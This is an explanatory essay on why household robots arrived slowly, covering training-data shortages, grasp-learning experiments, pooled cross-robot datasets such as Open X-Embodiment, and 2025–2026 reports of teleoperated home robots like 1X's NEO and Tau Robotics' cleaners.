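Cameras therefore seem to be enough for chores in which the contact is visible and mistakes do little harm. Holson's proposed tests for humanoids include hanging up a dress shirt that has one sleeve inside out and fastening at least one button, and wiping peanut butter off the robot's own hand. In these tests, the fingers block the camera's view of much of what matters, and the robot has to control force as well as position. Clearing a table falls between these two kinds of chore. A camera can guide the hand to a sturdy mug, but a thin wine glass leaves much less room for error.

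Some developers are now adding touch. At a workshop in 2025, Pulkit Agrawal's group at MIT presented a glove with a robot hand fixed about ten centimetres from the wearer's own. The wearer moves both hands together and feels the forces on the robot's finger joints, while sensors in the robot's fingers and palm record the contact. Vargas (2026) reports in *Home robots can already walk* that 1X's home robot NEO has tactile sensors and force control in its hands, but still needs more reliable autonomy before it can handle everyday chores. Better hands do not solve the problem Brooks describes, because people have been collecting speech, pictures and text for other purposes for decades, while almost every recording of touch has to be newly made by robots or people wearing such gloves.

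## How much practice could a robot learn from?

The data shortage extends beyond touch. Until recently, a laboratory that wanted recordings of a robot doing any task had to make them itself.

Text for training language models is much easier to get because the internet is full of it. Potter (2026) explains in *How to Train Your Robot* that a developer can take any passage, hide what comes next and train a model to predict it. Each passage supplies both the question and the answer, and yields many examples. OpenAI trained its language model GPT-3 on about 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) from the internet.

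Pictures took more work, but the photographs already existed. To build ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, researchers searched the photo-sharing site Flickr for the name of each category, then paid people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, to check the results, according to *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021). At least ten people voted on each of a sample of pictures in every category, according to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014). A program used those votes to decide how much agreement the other pictures needed, since people agree more easily about cats than about Burmese cats. ImageNet grew to about 14 million pictures in almost 21,000 categories, and the set for its 2012 contest had about 1.2 million pictures, according to *Training Convolutional Networks with Web Images* (2018).

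A robot needs examples that pair what its cameras and joint sensors measured at one moment with the movement that came next. A film of somebody cooking shows the hands but not the commands that would make a robot's arm do the same. Researchers could still label photographs with good places to grip, as they did for the Cornell grasping dataset, a standard test for grasping programs. One common version has 885 pictures of 240 objects, according to *Lightweight Convolutional Neural Network with Gaussian-based Grasping Representation for Robotic Grasping Detection* (2021). The extended version in *Deep Learning for Detecting Robotic Grasps* (2013) has 1,035 pictures of 280 objects. The 2012 ImageNet set had more than a thousand times as many pictures.

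Paying more people to label pictures would not have solved the problem. Pinto and Gupta (2015), in *Supersizing Self-supervision*, point out that most objects have too many possible grips for anyone to mark them all. People also tend to mark the handle of a cup, even if the robot could hold the cup just as well elsewhere. An unmarked spot may therefore be a good place to grip, so a program cannot safely learn from it what to avoid.

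### Robots that practise by themselves

Pinto and Gupta had a Baxter, a two-armed robot, learn to grasp objects by trial and error. People only switched it on and scattered objects on a table in front of it. The robot chose a spot and an angle at random, closed its gripper, lifted, and used a force sensor to check whether it was holding anything. Of about 40,000 random tries, 8 percent succeeded. The researchers trained a neural network on the results and let it choose the next 7,000 or so tries, of which 38 percent succeeded. In a final test, the robot lifted unfamiliar objects in 66 percent of 150 attempts.

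The robot's roughly 50,000 tries took 700 hours in total, or 50 seconds a try. It ran eight to ten hours a day, so the work took less than three months. It used both arms, and a single arm might have needed about five months.

Google then used more robots. In *Learning Hand-Eye Coordination for Robotic Grasping with Deep Learning* (2016), Levine, Pastor and colleagues had between 6 and 14 arms pick objects out of bins for two months and recorded about 800,000 attempts. At the same pace, one arm would have needed 12 to 28 months. Alex Krizhevsky, whose neural network had won the 2012 ImageNet contest, was a co-author.

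The network took a camera picture and a proposed movement of the gripper, and estimated the chance that closing the fingers after that movement would catch something. Two to five times a second, the program scored 64 possible movements, generated new ones similar to the best six, and repeated this before sending a command. The robot could therefore correct its aim on the way down. It counted a grasp as successful if the fingers stopped more than a centimetre apart. For thin objects, it compared pictures of the bin taken before and after it let go.

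The researchers also trained the network on parts of the data and had the robot clear bins of unfamiliar objects. These are the failure rates over the first 30 grasps:

| Training data | Failed grasps |
|---|---|
| First eighth | 47.5% |
| First quarter | 36.7% |
| First half | 25.0% |
| All of it | 17.5% |
| None (hand-written program) | 50.8% |

More practice clearly helped, but the table exaggerates how much of the gain came from quantity alone. The robots improved as they went along, so the later recordings were also better and contained more pictures per attempt. The hand-written program was also at a disadvantage because its depth camera was about a metre from the tabletop and could not make out small, flat objects.

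A robot can learn to grasp by practicing without supervision because a failed attempt does almost no harm and the robot can tell by itself whether it succeeded. A robot practicing putting away wine glasses could break them, and it could not tell by itself whether it had put them away properly. Levine and colleagues also doubted that their network would work on shelves, since every attempt was on a flat surface.

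To teach robots a wider range of skills, Google went back to human teachers, who demonstrated tasks on 13 wheeled robots in office kitchens over 17 months (Brohan, Brown and colleagues, 2022, *RT-1*). They recorded about 130,000 episodes covering more than 700 instructions, such as "place water bottle upright". The resulting policy carried out 97 percent of the instructions it had practised. It managed 76 percent of new instructions that combined familiar actions and objects, and 59 percent in unfamiliar kitchens or on unfamiliar surfaces.

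A single robot would have needed more than 18 years to collect these 130,000 demonstrations at the same pace. Little of that time can have been practice. If each demonstration lasted half a minute, together they would fill only about 1,100 hours, or six and a half weeks without a break. Much of the rest was presumably spent arranging objects, repairing and charging robots, and waiting for people.

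### Recording people instead of robots

Teleoperation produces examples that match the robot exactly, because they come from that robot. But each hour of recording takes up a robot and a person. According to Potter, teleoperation is also clumsy, and only a fraction of the recordings may be useful for training. At an assumed wage of $20 an hour, a million hours would cost $20 million in wages alone. To finish in a year, a company would need about 500 robots, each in use for 2,000 hours.

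Companies have found ways to waste less practice data. The American start-up Physical Intelligence trained its π0.7 model on slow and failed attempts as well as good ones, with labels for quality and speed, according to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*. For its earlier π0.5, the company combined recordings from several kinds of source, including simpler robots. AgiBot World, another large set of robot recordings, has more than a million episodes of 217 tasks, according to OpenDriveLab's *Introducing AgiBot World Colosseo* (2025).

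The largest data sets of 2026 come from recording people. The American start-up Generalist AI has sent out thousands of grippers that people wear like gloves while they tie zip ties or open bags of chips, according to The Daily Upside's *Can $2 Billion Startup Generalist AI Solve the Robot Training Conundrum?*. Human Archive puts head cameras on gig workers, and Shift has offered to clean apartments for free if it can film the work. A worn gripper records the movement of the fingers as well as the scene, and it doesn't require a robot. People also work faster this way than when they control a robot.

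| Recordings | Size | Time for a single robot or person |
|---|---|---|
| Pinto and Gupta, 2015 | 50,000 attempts | Under three months at the original pace |
| Levine and colleagues, 2016 | 800,000 attempts | 1 to 2.3 years at the original pace |
| Brohan and colleagues, 2022 | 130,000 episodes | 18 years at the original pace |
| Generalist, November 2025 | 270,000 hours | 31 years without a break |
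| Generalist, April 2026 | 500,000 hours | 57 years without a break |
| Dyna Robotics, August 2026 | 1 million hours | 114 years without a break |

Generalist first trains a model on these recordings of people, which is called pretraining, and then adds a little practice on a robot. In April 2026 Generalist reported results for three tasks: servicing robot vacuums, folding boxes and packing phones. Its previous model, GEN-0, succeeded 19 percent of the time on average without pretraining and 64 percent with it. The new model, GEN-1, reached 99 percent with about an hour of robot recordings per task. The rise from 19 to 64 percent is better evidence that more data helps than the rise to 99 percent, because GEN-1 also had better training methods and more computing. All three are bench tasks with known objects, and Generalist admits that other tasks it tried did not reach 99 percent.

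By August, the pretrained model succeeded 59 percent of the time on ten simple tasks after seeing each one done once, according to Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners*. Five minutes of recordings per task raised the success rate to 83 percent.

Ordinary video from a head-mounted camera is cheaper still. For *EgoScale* (2026), NVIDIA and university researchers labelled the hand movements in 20,854 hours of it and trained a policy on the result. They found that its prediction error fell steadily as they added more video. *DreamDojo* uses 44,000 hours to train a world model, a program that predicts what the camera would show after an action. In August, Dyna Robotics (2026) announced a model pretrained on more than a million hours, without any robot recordings, and said it planned to reach ten million.

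Topic Queue's *A Million Hours of Human Video, Zero Robot Frames* gives Dyna's results on 14 tasks after some training on robots. The average score was 20 percent with 1,000 hours of video, 28 with 10,000, 45 with 100,000 and 53 with a million. On average, each tenfold increase added 11 points. If that continued, ten million hours would bring the score to about 64 percent and 100 million to about 75. Scores on single tasks can jump more suddenly, though. The score for turning a key in a lockbox stayed at zero up to 100,000 hours and reached 90 percent at a million.

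Examples are easiest to produce in simulation, because a computer can make and label them without people or robots. The simulated Jacquard set has 50,000 pictures of 11,000 objects and more than a million labelled grasps. In the tests by Brohan and colleagues, simulated practice raised the robot's success rate from 23 to 87 percent with objects it had never handled in reality. When the simulated practice covered only picking up an object and the robot then had to move it next to something else, the rate rose only from 7 to 33 percent. Small errors in simulated friction matter less in these simple tasks than in folding cloth or turning a key.

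Programs can also generate artificial video of robots at work. NVIDIA used such video to teach its GR00T N1.5 model actions that were missing from its teleoperated recordings. The model succeeded with new objects 15 percent of the time without extra training and 55 percent of the time after training on videos of people with those objects.

### Is robotics 100,000 years short?

Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, thinks robots are still a very long way from having enough data. In *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap"*, Goldberg (2025) estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read or view the text and pictures used to train a large vision-language model. The largest set of robot recordings that Goldberg knew of in August 2025 held about one year of data. At that rate, collecting as much data for a general-purpose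 robot as ChatGPT had would take 100,000 years.

The first figure comes from a post on X by Kevin Black of Physical Intelligence, but a rough calculation supports it. Someone reading 250 words a minute, day and night, would get through about 175 million tokens a year, if a token is three-quarters of a word. Potter writes that the biggest models train on tens of trillions of tokens. At that rate, reading 20 trillion tokens would take about 114,000 years, while GPT-3's 300 billion would take only about 1,700.

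The gap therefore depends on which language model a robot has to match. Generalist compares its progress to that of GPT-3, which was good enough for some paid work, such as writing advertisements. A person would need about 15 times as long to read GPT-3's training text as to watch Dyna's 114 years of video, and Goldberg's figure is almost 900 times as long as the video. The comparison is loose because nobody knows whether a robot learns as much from an hour of practice as a language model does from an hour's worth of text.

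Goldberg would not count most of the new recordings in full, because he thinks training data for robots must combine video with the robot's own movement commands. YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video, but he says programs cannot recover precise finger movements from two-dimensional footage, and he does not expect anyone to solve that problem in the foreseeable future. He also considers simulation unreliable for handling objects, because the result depends on tiny contacts and changes in friction that are hard to measure. An error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water.

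In January 2026, two months after Generalist declared that robotics was "no longer limited by data", Goldberg repeated the argument in an interview, *Robotics, Art, and the 100,000-Year Data Gap* (Goldberg and Euchner, 2026). Results since then count against the strict version of his claim, because models pretrained without any robot recordings now need only minutes or hours of them to learn a simple task. None of these results shows a robot handling fragile objects reliably in an ordinary home, so they do not refute his point about precision.

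Others think the gap is large but expect to close it. Yao Maoqing of the Chinese robot maker AgiBot told a forum in Shanghai in July 2026 that robotics had less than a ten-thousandth of the data used to train the leading language models. Dong's Chinese news report, *机器人“ChatGPT时刻”最快两年*, quotes Yao's estimate that a robot that follows open-ended instructions straight out of the box may require about 100 million hours (11,400 years) of data. He expects a robot trained on that much data to succeed at common tasks 70 or 80 percent of the time, which would still mean frequent failures. Even so, several speakers at the forum expected a breakthrough within two to five years.

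Tesla plans to have its robots produce the data. According to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Predicts Tesla's Optimus Robot Will Wash, Dry and Put Away*, Musk said in 2026 that 10,000 to 20,000 Optimus humanoids would have to practise by themselves to generate enough data. Prototypes already do this in what Tesla calls the Optimus Academy. If the whole fleet practised day and night, it would record 10,000 to 20,000 years of practice a year and reach Goldberg's 100,000 years in five to ten years.

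That calculation treats every hour as equally useful, but a robot that has learned to open a drawer gains little from opening it another thousand times. Generalist found that the quality and variety of its recordings mattered more than the number of hours, and a fleet in one building encounters far fewer kinds of kitchen than people recording in thousands of homes. Practice can also be expensive. Yao warned that one failure can destroy parts or an entire robot, which was not a problem for Google's arms with their bins of office supplies.

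Goldberg also wants robots to collect the data, but while doing paid work. Engineers would use established methods, such as explicit models of geometry and motion, to make a robot reliable enough for one job, and its recordings would then help it learn related ones. Ambi Robotics, which he co-founded, has collected 22 years of recordings in four years by sorting more than 100 million packages. But sorting parcels teaches only a narrow range of the skills a household robot needs, and there is no comparable first job in homes yet.

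Much of this dispute depends on how well robots can combine skills they already have. If a robot must have seen nearly every chore in nearly every kitchen, even 100 million hours may be too few. If it can combine a few thousand skills in new ways, it needs far fewer hours. The training sets are so large that it is hard to tell whether a combination is new. Physical Intelligence presented π0.7 loading a sweet potato into an air fryer as a new combination of familiar skills. The company said it had found only two episodes of a robot closing an air fryer in its data. The Decoder found another recording in the training data, of a robot arm opening an air fryer and putting a bottle inside. The model also needed a person to talk it through the steps.

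### Would more practice have helped before 2012?

A shortage of data can explain the delay before 2012 only if the learning methods of that time could have used more data. Pinto and Gupta's experiment is a good test of this, because they tried older methods on the same 50,000 attempts. Each program had to predict whether a given grasp had worked. Half of the grasps had, so guessing would score 50 percent.

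| Method | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Best hand-written rules | 62.1% |
| Comparison with the most similar past attempts | 69.4% |
| Support vector machine | 73.3% |
| Neural network trained only on the grasps | 64.6% |
| Neural network trained on ImageNet first | 76.9% |
| The same network after further rounds of practice | 79.5% |

A support vector machine learns a boundary between two classes of example, here successful and failed grasps. This one used a method that researchers designed in 2005 for describing the edges in an image. It beat the rules by 11 points, so a laboratory in the late 2000s would have gained something from 50,000 recorded grasps. It also beat the neural network trained only on the grasps. The network beat the support vector machine only when it had already been trained on photographs from ImageNet, which its creators first presented in 2009.

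Better predictions about grasps would have made a robot drop fewer cups, but they would not have taught it to clear a table. That takes a method that can learn many tasks at once, and the method matters even when there is plenty of data. Brohan and colleagues trained three kinds of network on the same recordings, and on familiar instructions these succeeded 65, 72 and 97 percent of the time. Size matters as well. In tests described in Generalist's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction*, models with a billion adjustable numbers, or parameters, soon stopped benefiting from more data, while models with six or seven billion kept improving. For the larger models, Generalist describes the error *L* after training on *D* recordings as

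*L* = (*D*<sub>c</sub> / *D*)<sup>*α*</sup>

where *D*<sub>c</sub> and *α* are constants estimated from the results. Each doubling of the data cuts the error by the same proportion, about 7 percent if *α* were 0.1. No laboratory before 2012 had a robot policy that followed such a curve over hundreds of thousands of hours.

Before 2012, a shortage of recordings was probably one of at least two limits, and more recordings alone would have produced better grasping but not a household robot. The case that data was the limit is much stronger after 2012, when suitable networks and ImageNet's pictures were both available. According to Epoch AI, the largest robot models in 2025 still used only about 1 percent of the training computation of the leading models in other fields, so a lack of computing for training was not holding them back.

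Even then, it took three years for anyone to record 50,000 grasps and ten to record 130,000 varied demonstrations. Pinto and Gupta needed one robot and Google needed 13, so a well-funded laboratory could have afforded the robots sooner. But until the first of these experiments, nobody had shown that so much repetitive work would be worthwhile.

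## Why could one laboratory not use what another's robot had learned?

Laboratories could in principle have divided the work of recording practice, but what one robot had learned was usually of little use to any other. Twenty laboratories with 50,000 attempts each would have had a million between them, and by 2010 they could have posted the files online. Van de Molengraft, Beetz and Fukuda (2011) remarked in *A Special Issue Toward a WWW for Robots* that almost every robot already had access to the World Wide Web.

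### A file that fitted one van

Before about 2015, a robot's trained results were mostly maps, models of objects and hand-tuned settings. A few robots also had a small neural network, such as ALVINN, the road-following network that Dean Pomerleau later replaced with RALPH. In *ALVINN* (Pomerleau, 1989), the network had 1,217 inputs: a camera picture of 30 by 32 points, a laser range picture of 8 by 32 points, and one number for whether the road had been lighter than its surroundings in the previous picture. The inputs fed 29 intermediate units, which fed 46 outputs. Forty-five of the outputs stood for steering directions from sharp left to sharp right, and the van took the direction with the highest value.

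Training adjusted the strengths of ALVINN's roughly 37,000 connections until 1,200 simulated road pictures produced roughly the right steering. This took half an hour. ALVINN then drove a van along a 400-metre path through a wood at half a metre a second. Pomerleau's colleagues had needed many months to tune a conventional program to a similar standard. A 9,600-bit-per-second modem could send the 37,000 strengths, at 32 bits each, in about two minutes.

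Another laboratory could have made little use of that file. Each connection from the camera corresponds to one point in the picture. If the camera points a few degrees further to the right, the road shifts to the left in the picture, and the network steers left although the van is in the middle of the road. Pomerleau wrote that a change in the camera's orientation would require "an entirely new set of road images", which is one reason he simulated them. The intermediate units also depended on the training roads, responding to whole roads when all the roads had the same width and to single edges when the widths varied.

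It soon became easier to train a new network than to borrow one. Pomerleau (1990), in *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, reported that ALVINN could learn to drive the van in under five minutes by watching a human driver. A laboratory with its own van and driver therefore had little reason to use another laboratory's results.

Other results were also tied to their robots. The grasps stored for the PR2 suited its gripper. The Osaka robot's laser map covered only one height, so it could mislead a robot with a taller body or a lower sensor.

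### The same movement on another arm

Robot arms are harder to match than vans. If one laboratory records the joint angles its arm uses to reach a mug, and another replays them on an arm whose forearm is 45 centimetres long instead of 40, the second arm's hand ends up 5 centimetres past the right position. That is more than half the width of a mug, so the hand knocks the mug over or misses it.

Arms of the same model also differ. If the shoulder's zero position is wrong by one degree, a hand 80 centimetres away misses by 1.4 centimetres. If the camera points two degrees away from where the program assumes, the program misjudges the position of a mug one metre away by 3.5 centimetres. A second robot whose elbow bends less far may be unable to follow the recorded route, and then has to approach the mug from another side, for which it has no recording. The software may differ too, with one program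 giving distances in millimetres from the robot's base and another in metres from the hand.

Waibel, Beetz and colleagues (2011) found in *A World Wide Web for Robots* that most data for robots depended on particular hardware, "which limits reuse to identical robots". Sharing already worked between identical robots. The paper describes how Kiva Systems, a warehouse robot company, had 1,000 robots share one model of their surroundings.

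### Sharing code

Laboratories had more success sharing programs. *ROS* (Quigley, Gerkey and colleagues, 2009) introduced the Robot Operating System. Despite its name, it is a layer of communication between programs that runs on top of an ordinary operating system. Morgan Quigley had built a forerunner at Stanford University in 2006 and 2007, according to Abbey's listing of *Programming Robots with ROS*. He then developed ROS with colleagues at Stanford and at Willow Garage, the maker of the PR2.

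A robot that uses ROS runs many small programs, which send each other messages in agreed formats. A camera program publishes its pictures under a name, and any program that needs pictures subscribes to that name, whichever camera took them. A programmer defines a new kind of message in a short text file, and ROS writes the code to handle it, turning a three-line description of a point cloud into 137 lines of C++ or 96 of Python. A researcher testing a new way to grasp objects needed about a dozen programs, including drivers for the camera and arm, and could now borrow most of them and write only one.

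By 2009, programmers had defined more than 400 types of message for ROS and published several hundred packages of software. Many of these were older programs for vision, planning and navigation, adapted to work with ROS. Quigley and colleagues thought indoor navigation was mature enough to work reasonably well "out of the box", and one command started all five of its programs. ROS also kept track of where each camera and joint was relative to the others, which cleared up some of the confusion over units and starting points.

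Laboratories could use each other's code because it kept a robot's measurements separate from the method. A planning program needs the length of the forearm, and the installer can change that number from 40 to 45. In the neural network ALVINN, the position of the camera affected thousands of connection strengths, and no single number recorded it. ROS could carry a network's images and commands between programs, but it could not adapt the network to a different robot.

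### Recipes for serving a drink

RoboEarth, a project funded by the European Union, tried to share knowledge as well as code. Its database held maps, object models and "action recipes", which are lists of steps for a task. The recipe for serving a drink to someone in bed includes finding the bottle, driving to it, grasping it, driving to the bed and handing the bottle over. Grasping has its own recipe, in which the robot opens the gripper, reaches, closes the gripper and lifts.

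In 2011 Waibel and colleagues described three demonstrations. In the first, three-wheeled and four-wheeled football robots took turns exploring a maze of 48 squares. Each robot downloaded a shared table that rated every move from every square, improved it and uploaded it again, until all of them took the shortest route. In the second, a robot that knew nothing about a mock hospital room downloaded a map, a model of a bottle and instructions for serving a drink, and then served one. In the third, a sensitive robot arm worked out the radius and axis of a cupboard door's swing and uploaded them. A different robot with less accurate sensors used them to open the door.

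These were proofs of concept, and the article gives no success rates for them, but they show which kinds of knowledge robots with different bodies could share. The radius of a door and the shortest way through a maze are the same for every robot because they are facts about the surroundings. A recipe, however, only names skills such as "Grasp", and each robot needed its own program for them. The robot that served the drink had programs for moving and seeing before it downloaded anything.

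A conference presentation by RoboEarth (2013) illustrated the idea of robots sharing skills with a scene from *The Matrix* in which Trinity cannot fly a helicopter until a colleague loads the skill into her brain. But RoboEarth's recipes were closer to a checklist for somebody who could already fly. Waibel and colleagues listed the lack of standard connections to robot hardware among the great challenges, and warned that more information does not automatically make a robot perform better.

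### One network, many bodies

About ten years later, researchers stopped trying to make the data independent of the robot. O'Neill, Rehman and colleagues (2023), in *Open X-Embodiment*, pooled 60 existing data sets from 34 laboratories. These held more than a million episodes from 22 types of robot, including single arms, two-armed machines and four-legged ones. The researchers trained their networks on the data they had at the time, which came from nine types of arm.

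The networks receive camera pictures and a written instruction, and output the hand's movement in three directions, its rotation about three axes, and how far to open the gripper. Each robot's own controller works out the joint angles, so differences in forearm length no longer matter. The researchers also rescaled each laboratory's numbers to a common range and reversed the rescaling when a robot carried out the command. If one arm moves at most 4 centimetres in a step and another 20, an output of half the maximum means 2 centimetres for the first and 10 for the second.

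Many other differences remained. Cameras stood in different positions, the numbers in a robot's commands meant positions in some laboratories and speeds in others, and "forward" did not always point the same way. The same output could therefore move two robots quite differently. The network receives only the pictures and the instruction, so it has to learn to tell from these which kind of robot it is controlling and what its commands will do. A new camera position made ALVINN's training useless, but a network trained with many camera positions can learn to allow for them.

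O'Neill and colleagues ran 3,600 trials on six robots. In five laboratories with small data sets, they compared a shared network of 35 million parameters with the method each laboratory had developed for its own data. The shared network did better in four of the five. Its average success rate was 50 percent higher than that of the laboratories' methods, and also 50 percent higher than that of RT-1, an earlier Google network of the same design, trained on each laboratory's data alone. Because the designs were the same, the extra data must account for the gain over RT-1.

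On two larger data sets, the results were mixed. One came from a small arm called WidowX, which the researchers tested at two universities, and the other from Google's robot.

| Network | WidowX at Stanford | WidowX at Berkeley | Google's robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original method | 13% | 13% | Not tested |
| RT-1, trained on that data set alone | 40% | 30% | 92% |
| Shared network, 35 million parameters | 27% | 27% | 73% |
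| Shared network, 55 billion parameters | 50% | 30% | 91% |

The small shared network did worse than RT-1 in every column, which suggests it had too few parameters to learn from so many robots at once. The large network was clearly ahead only at Stanford. It had also learned from text and pictures on the web, so its lead there may not come from the other robots' data.

A separate test gives better evidence that skills passed between robots without anyone programming a translation. The researchers asked Google's robot to do tasks that were missing from its own recordings but present in those of the WidowX arm. A 55-billion-parameter network trained on the Google robot's recordings succeeded 27 percent of the time. Adding the other robots' recordings raised this to 76 percent, while leaving out only the WidowX recordings lowered it to 43 percent.

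### Toyota's comparison

Roboticists rarely run enough trials to be sure of such gains. If a robot's true success rate is 50 percent, the result of 50 trials is typically off by about 7 points, so two networks that score 45 and 55 percent may be equally good. The Toyota Research Institute's *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025) warns that many robotics papers may be measuring statistical noise.

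The study compared a general model with specialists, which are networks trained from scratch on a single task, in 1,800 trials on real robots and more than 47,000 in simulation. The general model first learned from about 1,700 hours of recordings, of which about 1,150 came from the Open X-Embodiment collection and the rest from Toyota. The researchers then fine-tuned it, training it further on recordings of the task being tested. The people who scored the real trials did not know which network was running. They set up each scene by matching the camera's picture to a stored image, so that every network started from the same arrangement.

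The fine-tuned model did better than the specialists overall, especially when conditions changed. On 16 simulated tasks from its training data, it was clearly better on three under normal conditions and on ten when the researchers altered things like lighting, colours and camera positions. When real robots had to set a breakfast table, the specialist never finished. A model fine-tuned on 15 percent of the recordings for that task got further than the specialist trained on all of them.

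These results could have come from Toyota's own recordings rather than other laboratories' data. To check, the researchers trained the model with and without the outside data and compared the results on five simulated tasks. When the model had up to half of the recordings for a task, it completed more of the task if it had also trained on the outside data. The outside data mattered less when the model had all the recordings for the task. This is good evidence that data from other robots can partly replace data from one's own.

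Toyota's tests do not show that its skills would work elsewhere, since they all took place on its own two-armed stations or in simulations of them. The general model also did not work well enough without fine-tuning. In the eight comparisons on real robots, it was worse than the specialist in three and indistinguishable from it in five.

Sharing data still required careful bookkeeping. The outside recordings often had only one arm, so the researchers filled in zeros for the other. When a recording had no instruction, they used "do something useful". After the tests, they found that their code had mistakenly rescaled some recordings with another data set's numbers. The corrected model did better under changed conditions in a smaller simulated test.

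### Would pooling have worked in 2010?

By 2010 the learning methods were a greater obstacle than transferring the data. In tests by O'Neill and colleagues, a network of 35 million parameters, almost a thousand times as many as ALVINN had, did worse with pooled data on robots that already had plenty of their own. A network of 5 billion parameters scored zero on tasks taken from the WidowX arm when trained from scratch, and 49 percent when first trained on data from the web. Nobody in 2010 had networks of that size or a way to train them on the web's pictures and text, so pooling data would probably have helped little beyond grasping.

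Laboratories might have been able to start combining their data a few years before 2023. All 60 data sets already existed when the collaboration combined them, and an earlier collection, RoboNet, had covered several types of robot in 2019. The small shared network also improved results on small data sets, so those gains did not require a giant model. Poor organisation may therefore explain a few years of the delay, but not decades.

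A common robot body may not have solved the problem much sooner. Google came close to testing this in its office kitchens, where robots of the same type could share practice, but their shared policy did much worse in unfamiliar surroundings. In *Where Autonomy Works*, Rivière and Denain (2026) still call transfer to new objects, places and tasks the main bottleneck, although every leading company working on the hardest household and industrial tasks now starts from a pretrained model.

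A laboratory still cannot simply download a skill. O'Neill and colleagues tested only types of robot that were already in their collection. Toyota's model needed new recordings for each task to beat specialist models, though only a third to a fifth as many as they needed.

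## Were the body, the reliability and the price good enough?

Better computing, networks, sensors and practice can make a robot easier to control, but they would not have brought robots into homes sooner if the machines were too clumsy, broke down too often or cost too much. Moravec did not blame the robots' bodies, because the arms in car factories could already do manual work. But a household robot, unlike a factory arm, has to move around, handle both a frying pan and a teaspoon, and work next to children.

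Teleoperation is a better test of the body, because a human operator supplies the judgement. A success shows that the body can do the chore, but not that it can do it quickly, cheaply or every day. A failure is harder to interpret, because the hands may be too clumsy or the operator may have a poor view, a delayed picture or no sense of touch.

By 2007 some robot bodies had passed this test for simple tasks, such as fetching a drink. Since 2025 journalists have watched operators control robots doing ordinary housework, and a few have timed the work.

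### NEO fetches a bottle

In October 2025 the American company 1X began taking orders for NEO, a humanoid robot for the home that costs $20,000, or $499 a month. When a Wall Street Journal reporter spent a day with NEO at the company's headquarters, a person in a virtual-reality headset controlled everything it did, according to SlashGear's *Yes, The Neo Robot Is Real*.

In one of the first press tests, reported by the Czech technology site SMARTmania, NEO under such control took more than a minute to fetch a bottle of water from the refrigerator and two minutes to fold one garment, and it nearly fell over while closing a dishwasher. The body could therefore fetch and fold, but at that speed a load of 20 garments would take 40 minutes to fold, several times as long as most people need.

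NEO was slow to reach customers too. On 30 April 2026 1X (2026) announced that its factory in Hayward, California, had started full-scale production. The robots were going to its laboratory and internal home tests, with the first customer deliveries planned for later that year. SMARTmania reported that employees got the robots from the first weeks of production, and expected some American customers to receive theirs before the end of 2026 and buyers abroad to wait until at least 2027. The press tests therefore show what 1X's own operators could do with NEO, but not how well it holds up after months in a customer's home.

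1X has made the remote operator part of the product. If its NEO robot has not learned a chore, the owner can book a session with an employee, who does the chore by controlling the robot remotely. NEO records the movements to learn from them.

### Cleaning flats in San Francisco

In the summer of 2026 a start-up called Tau Robotics began cleaning customers' flats in San Francisco with humanoids that cost about $50,000 each to make, according to CBS News' *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen*. Human technicians supervise the robots through headsets and take over when they get stuck. A co-founder has since said that the robots can vacuum and mop without help, but an operator still has to guide them through loading a dishwasher, making a bed or scrubbing a bathtub.

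*MIT Technology Review Tests Humanoid Robot Cleaning Service in San Francisco* (Newsroom America, 2026) describes a cleaning booked by a reporter from the magazine who did not at first identify as a journalist. The robot struggled on the front stairs, stalled repeatedly and left before the hour was over. Tau blamed heat, which had shut down the operator's equipment, and offered another visit. The second cleaning went better, although the robot left taps dripping and knocked things over.

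In October a reporter from MarketWatch tried two of the robots. According to Kurir's *Počelo je, snimci obilaze svet*, a Serbian account of several such visits, the robots vacuumed, dusted and mopped fairly well. They had much more trouble gripping dishes and putting them in the dishwasher, and cutlery was the hardest. One robot took about four minutes to fold a towel and just over a minute to fold a pair of jeans. On an earlier job, a robot had broken a dish. But a customer who hired a robot in August said that it made the bed, cleaned the bathroom and vacuumed more slowly than a human cleaner would have, and that none of the work had to be redone.

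Each report covers a single visit, and by November Tau had completed only a couple of hundred cleanings. The reports still agree that a 2026 robot body controlled by a person can do most of the work of cleaning a flat, but slowly and with accidents.

### Why is the operator so slow?

The operator recognises the objects and decides what to do with them, so the slowness cannot come from poor judgement. The remaining possible causes are the robot's hands, its lack of touch, the camera view and the controls.

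The hands are part of the explanation, because the robots did well with mops and badly with forks. A mop has a thick handle that stays in the hand, and an error of a few centimetres does no harm. A fork is thin, lies flat on the counter and has to go into a small slot. Tau's robots pick up forks with 3D-printed claws. More dexterous hands exist but cost more, and makers may decide that simple pincers will do.

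Even the best robot hands are less sensitive than human ones. Hindustan Times quotes Ludovic Righetti, a roboticist at New York University, on how easily people can find a single grain of sand by touch. A woman took about four times as long to light a match with numbed fingertips, so missing touch alone could account for much of an operator's slowness in delicate work. Touch sensors in the robot's hand, like those NEO now has, help an operator only if the controls let the operator feel what the sensors detect.

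Network delay probably matters less in these cases. Ji (2026) reports in *Can a $55,000 robot load the dishwasher?* that during the MarketWatch visit the operators were at Tau's headquarters, a few miles away. A signal crosses that distance in a tiny fraction of a second, although compressing the video and moving the robot's motors take longer.

A comparison of two towel-folding robots suggests that the method of control explains a good deal of the difference in their speed. The French laundry robot in Popular Science's *Robots are finally folding towels* has pincers, works without an operator and reaches 68 percent of a human worker's output. If the worker takes 15 seconds per towel, the robot takes about 22, while Tau's robot needed four minutes, about 11 times as long. The French robot had the advantage of identical white towels and a body designed for the job, but it shows that simple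 grippers can fold cloth faster than Tau's did. Steering a robot through a headset may therefore make its body seem less capable than it is, and a well-trained policy could be faster than the operator it learned from.

Humanoid robots look nimble but are heavy, Ken Goldberg told CBS News, and one that falls may hit somebody as it thrashes about trying to get up. "You wouldn't want this thing anywhere near a child or a baby," he said. Tau's technicians can make a robot lie down on the floor if something goes wrong. NEO weighs 30 kilograms, has a soft covering, and moves with artificial tendons that limit how hard it can push. Makers have to compromise, because a robot strong enough for heavy work can also injure people. The wheeled robots of the 2000s were much less likely to fall, but they could not climb stairs.

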